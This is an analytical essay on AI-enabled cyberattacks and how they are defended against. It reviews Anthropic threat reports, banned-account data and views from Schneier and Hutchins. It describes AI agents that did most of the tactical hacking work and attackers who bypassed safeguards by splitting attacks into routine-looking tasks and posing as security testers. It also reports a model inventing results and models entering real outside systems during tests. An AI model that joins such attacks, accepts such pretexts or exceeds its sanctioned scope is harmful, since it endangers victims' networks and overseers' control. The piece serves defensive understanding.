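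Ordinary users, by contrast, mostly seem to have encountered generic lures. Tycoon2FA's customers relied on templates, and people had to come across the ClickFix advertisements themselves. Abu Qureshi of the security company BforeAI told IT Brew that attackers do use AI to personalise their messages, but he gave no figures. The FBI's count of AI-related complaints can't show how common this is either, because victims rarely know whether AI wrote an email.

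This casts some doubt on both the profit estimate and the reply to Johansen. By the experiment's numbers, replacing spam with a personal message adds about $1.35 in expected takings per email and costs around four cents, so Tycoon2FA's customers should have been quick to switch. Perhaps they were slow to adopt a new tool, and tailored phishing of ordinary people may still be coming. A click may also be worth much less to a criminal than the marketing figure implies.

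## Criminals and states using language models

In February 2024, OpenAI and Microsoft reported that hackers working for China, Russia, Iran and North Korea were using language models for research, translation and help with code. The hackers carried out the attacks themselves. Jacob Klein, who leads Anthropic's threat intelligence team, told CyberScoop that in March 2025 attackers were still copying and pasting from chatbot conversations. By that summer, some had AI agents working inside their victims' networks.

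Much of the public evidence for this change comes from Anthropic's reports on the misuse of its agent, Claude Code. Anthropic built Claude Code for programming, but it can also run hacking tools because it can run programs.

### Two attacks that used Claude Code

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes one criminal who may have attacked at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers, emergency services and government bodies. The criminal used Claude Code to scan thousands of VPN gateways for weak ones, collect passwords inside the victims' networks and sort the stolen files. Claude Code also read the victims' financial records to work out how much to demand. The criminal mostly demanded between $75,000 and $500,000, and threatened to publish the data. Anthropic doesn't say whether anyone paid.

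Anthropic concludes that one person can now have the impact of a criminal team. That seems plausible as far as labour goes, since someone would otherwise have to read thousands of files to find what would hurt each victim most. But this criminal also gave Claude Code a detailed file of preferred attack methods, which a beginner could not easily have written. The same report has better evidence that AI helps people with little skill. North Korean workers had got engineering jobs at technology companies under false pretences, and they seemed unable to do basic technical tasks without Claude. Their case fits Johansen's slogan about logins fairly well, because an employer gives a fake employee a working account.

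Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) describes a Chinese state-sponsored group that targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

The operators chose the targets. Their software then split each attack into small tasks and gave them to several copies of Claude, which looked for flaws, tried stolen passwords and sorted the data. Each task looked like routine technical work, and the operators claimed to be testing security for legitimate firms.

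Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work. People approved the important steps, such as moving from scouting to a break-in, using stolen passwords and choosing what data to take. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding and exploiting a flaw, while the human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack. Claude also invented results, reporting passwords that didn't work and presenting public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check everything.

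The 80–90% figure measures how much of the work Claude did, not how much the attackers gained from using it. In MalwareTech's *Machine Speed is a lie*, security researcher Marcus Hutchins draws a comparison with WannaCry, the ransomware worm he stopped in 2017. It had spread to millions of computers without AI or a person directing each infection, so by Anthropic's measure it did all of its own tactical work. However, a worm uses the same method everywhere, while Claude had to deal with a different network at each target.

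The example with the human approval also fits Johansen's view only in part. The attackers first got in through a flaw, using an exploit Claude had written, and then logged in with stolen credentials to move around inside.

### Objections to the November report

Many security professionals were unimpressed by Anthropic's report. Anthropic published no indicators of compromise, such as the addresses of the attackers' computers or traces of their tools. Murray (2025), in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks*, explains that reports of this kind usually include them. Other organisations can search their own records for these indicators to find out whether the same group attacked them.

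A commenter on Schneier on Security's *AI as Cyberattacker* (2025) questioned how much the omitted details would have helped, since the attackers mostly used free, widely used tools. That is fair about the tools, but the addresses could still have been useful. Anthropic notified organisations it knew the group had attacked, so the omission matters more for any victims it didn't know about, for example if the group was also using another company's model.

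Murray also found the report unsurprising, because many steps in a break-in resemble the programming that Claude Code already does well. He suggests the invented results may explain why so few of the attacks succeeded. But he thinks it would be foolish to assume AI hacking will stay this unreliable.

Some coverage overstated the campaign's success. CyberScoop wrote that the group had breached at least 30 organisations, but that was roughly the number it targeted. MITRE, which keeps a widely used catalogue of attacks, now lists the campaign, but its entry closely follows Anthropic's account and isn't independent confirmation.

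### How to read a vendor threat report

Anthropic can see what people do with Claude, but not what they do with other models or without AI. Every attacker it catches uses AI, so we can't use its cases to estimate what share of all attackers do. It says its findings probably apply to other leading models, which is reasonable but hard to check.

Outsiders can usually check very little because the conversations are private. Even the ransom notes in the August 2025 report are simulations. There is better evidence for the FortiGate attacks because, as Johansen noted in Vulnerable U, the attacker carelessly left AI-written attack plans, source code and victims' network details on a public server, where researchers could examine them.

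The reports also serve Anthropic's interests. Anthropic ends the November report by arguing that it should keep releasing models that people can misuse like this because defenders need them. This doesn't make the cases false, since a company has little to gain from inventing a story in which spies fooled its product. But the awkward details, such as how few attacks succeeded and that the model made up results, deserve more trust than Anthropic's description of the campaign as a "fundamental shift".

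Johansen's closest known comments are about other reports. On 20 February 2026, he complained that people were making up dangers of OpenClaw, an AI agent, when there were real ones to discuss. A week later, he doubted Anthropic's complaint about Chinese labs and compared their millions of requests to "copying the Google algorithm by searching a lot". On 6 March, he praised Google's count of zero-days because it showed what attackers were doing. Judging by these comments, he would probably accept Anthropic's attack cases but distrust the language used to describe them.

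### A year of banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. About two-thirds of the account holders used Claude to develop malware. Only 54, or 6.5%, used it to move from one computer to another inside a victim's network.

The authors gave each account a risk score from 0 to 100, which adds up the threat the person seems to pose, the model's contribution, and the actual or potential harm. Someone who builds working malware but never uses it can therefore still score highly. The share of accounts at medium risk or above rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though the authors say better detection may explain part of this. The increase is concerning, but it doesn't mean that attackers did more damage.

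The requests also changed a little. Attackers asked for less help with building tools and phishing, and more with tasks that usually follow a break-in, such as listing the accounts on a network. This is consistent with a move from advice to action. But the study included only accounts with enough detail to classify, and it's hard to know how that choice affected the trend.

### The September 2026 report

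Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) argues that AI has "collapsed the labor and tooling gap" between state hackers and individuals, and that investigators can no longer tell who is behind an attack from its sophistication. Reuters' *Anthropic disrupts Russian, Chinese AI campaigns targeting its Claude models* (2026) reports that people often oversaw operations rather than carrying them out themselves.

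The longest case concerns a Russian-speaking espionage group that targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe. Its agents tested its malware against security products and rebuilt it until the products no longer detected it. Although the group had state backing and used AI at every stage, it got in mainly by abusing a genuine sign-in page, a method similar to the ShinyHunters phone calls that Johansen described in February.

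One suspected ShinyHunters affiliate in the report searched 1.8 million Android apps for passwords and keys that developers had left in the code. Another copied more than 2,100 sets of access tokens, belonging to over 40 organisations, in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing nearly all the work.

The Russian group and ShinyHunters were already capable, so they are weak evidence that the skill gap has closed and better evidence that AI makes good attackers faster. CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* describes two cases that better support the claim that the gap has closed. In one, a lone hacktivist used stolen access to AI services to attack European political parties. In the other, a group that included Chinese undergraduates used Claude to search for flaws around the clock and found more than a dozen possible zero-days in network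 equipment in one month.

That is a lot compared with the 90 zero-days Google counted in all of 2025, though attackers had used those 90 and these were possible flaws. Anthropic also warns that its cases are the most notable it found, not typical misuse.

The September report is easier to check than the one from November 2025. Anthropic included indicators of compromise for the Russian case, and Microsoft had separately described in July part of the same operation, an attack on hotel Wi-Fi.

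### Schneier and Hutchins

Bruce Schneier, who has written about security for decades, would not be surprised by the undergraduates. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability*, posted on Schneier on Security on 8 July 2026, he argues that hacking once required skill, but computers have gradually separated that skill from the ability to do damage. First, skilled hackers wrote tools that others could use without understanding them. Now an AI model can carry out much of an attack with little direction.

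Johansen worries about who gains this ability. Doctors know how to poison people but rarely do it, partly because their long training includes ethics. AI gives dangerous abilities to people without that training. The comparison is weaker for hacking, where many highly skilled people are criminals or spies. His point about numbers is stronger, because many more people now have the ability, even if most would never misuse it.

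Schneier doesn't expect AI companies' safeguards to hold for long, since people can run open models on their own computers without them. He thinks having companies report malicious users might gain "a few months at best". For defence, he endorses what the intelligence agencies of five English-speaking countries had just recommended, and notes that experts have said most of it for decades.

Hutchins, writing in September 2026, thinks the danger from AI is mostly marketing so far. Security companies say attackers now move at "machine speed" and only AI can stop them. He replies that attackers have automated their work since the 1980s. CrowdStrike's figures show that attackers were already getting faster before ChatGPT, and he sees little evidence that AI explains the later gains in speed. Most criminals rent a finished service instead of building something with AI, because the service is cheaper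 and works better.

He also cites a test by the UK's AI Security Institute, in which Claude Mythos Preview took over a simulated company network in 3 of 10 attempts, although nobody was defending it. He estimates that each success cost between $8,000 and $42,000, enough for a criminal to hire several people. This is his weakest argument, because the model's results were still improving as the institute raised the budget, and both prices and models change quickly. A 30% success rate might also be good enough for a criminal with a valuable target.

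Hutchins's claim that AI-automated attacks are "extremely rare" and Anthropic's reports could both be right, though they seem to conflict. Anthropic looks for attackers among its own users and finds some very capable ones. Hutchins has studied criminals' systems for over a decade and sees mostly ordinary automation. Even several hundred attackers making serious use of AI would account for a small part of all cybercrime.

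Johansen falls somewhere between Schneier and Hutchins. In using the phrase "force multiplier," he accepts Schneier's point that AI gives unskilled people more power, and he shares Hutchins's suspicion of vendors. But Hutchins calls zero-days and AI attackers a distraction, while Johansen was alarmed in February by the models' ability to find flaws.

The main question to settle is whether AI helps unskilled attackers get through good defences or only helps them find more weak ones. An anonymous commenter on Schneier's essay argued that the number of unskilled attackers doesn't matter, because a defence that stops one of them stops them all. That is true if they all have the same limited ability. But if AI keeps raising that ability, as Schneier expects, a defence that stops them this year may not stop them next year.

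### Thirty minutes to respond

Johansen and Hutchins agree more closely about defence. Johansen bases his 30-minute target for containing a cloud intrusion on how fast attackers work. Park reports Johansen's estimate that attackers achieve some of their aims in 20 to 40 minutes and are well past the point of no return within an hour.

CrowdStrike reports that attackers in 2025 took an average of 29 minutes to get from their first foothold to another computer or a more powerful account, a measure known as "breakout time". A company that takes 30 minutes to respond is therefore slightly too slow for the average attacker. Hutchins adds that those 29 minutes must cover everything from the first alert to containment, including any meeting about whether to shut a system down. CrowdStrike's fastest case took 27 seconds, too fast for any human team to contain.

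Some attacks that use AI heavily give defenders more time to respond. In one ShinyHunters case, the attackers took about three hours to get from a single stolen developer token to full control of the victim's cloud systems. A company that met Johansen's target would probably have stopped them.

Speed doesn't help if the response fails to end every session. When employees log in through their company's central service, it issues a token, and each application they open then starts its own session. Revoking the token prevents new logins but may leave existing sessions open, which explains the 200 live sessions Johansen found. He wants teams to learn before an attack which applications end their sessions automatically and which ones someone must deal with separately.

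Hutchins describes a similar mistake on office networks, where a team wipes an infected computer but leaves the stolen passwords active, so the attacker returns. AI probably makes such mistakes more damaging, because agents can try stolen passwords on many systems at once.

He proposes that security software isolate a computer and lock the account as soon as it detects someone stealing credentials. These alerts are rarely false, and most companies' existing tools can already do this without generative AI. He would also limit what each account can reach, so that a stolen password gives an attacker less access. An automatic lockout will sometimes interrupt an innocent employee's work, but that is much less damaging than ransomware across the whole network.

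### What has happened since May 2026

Google has since reported a zero-day developed with AI, which suggests that AI-built exploits are more than a theoretical worry. But one more zero-day does little to weaken Johansen's claim that attackers mostly log in rather than use exploits, because he already expected 60 to 100 a year.

In October 2026, AI helped find flaws in PHP, a programming language from the 1990s that runs a large share of the world's websites. This fits the description of AI as good at finding flaws in old code. But old code can still be important, and as Johansen pointed out in February, a patch protects only the organisations that install it. He distinguishes between flaws that people find and flaws that attackers use, so the PHP discoveries would count against his view only if they led to widespread attacks.

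According to Schneier on Security, the five countries' agencies warned that AI models can hack into networks on their own, and that assumptions about cyber risk can go out of date within months. Yet they admitted that their recommendations to defenders were more urgent, not new. The lack of new advice is consistent with Johansen's view that AI mostly strengthens old methods, but it's weak support because the warning doesn't measure how many attackers use AI or how they get in.

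Johansen's remark that no AI super hacker had "escaped the lab" has held up less well, because several AI companies disclosed in 2026 that their models had entered real outside systems during tests. No criminal was directing the models, and they were still working on security tasks that their developers had set, so the incidents don't support the idea of an AI that sets out to attack people on its own. But they do show that a model can break into a stranger's systems without anyone intending it. Johansen's explanation that the companies had only trained their models to write better code doesn't rule out such break-ins.
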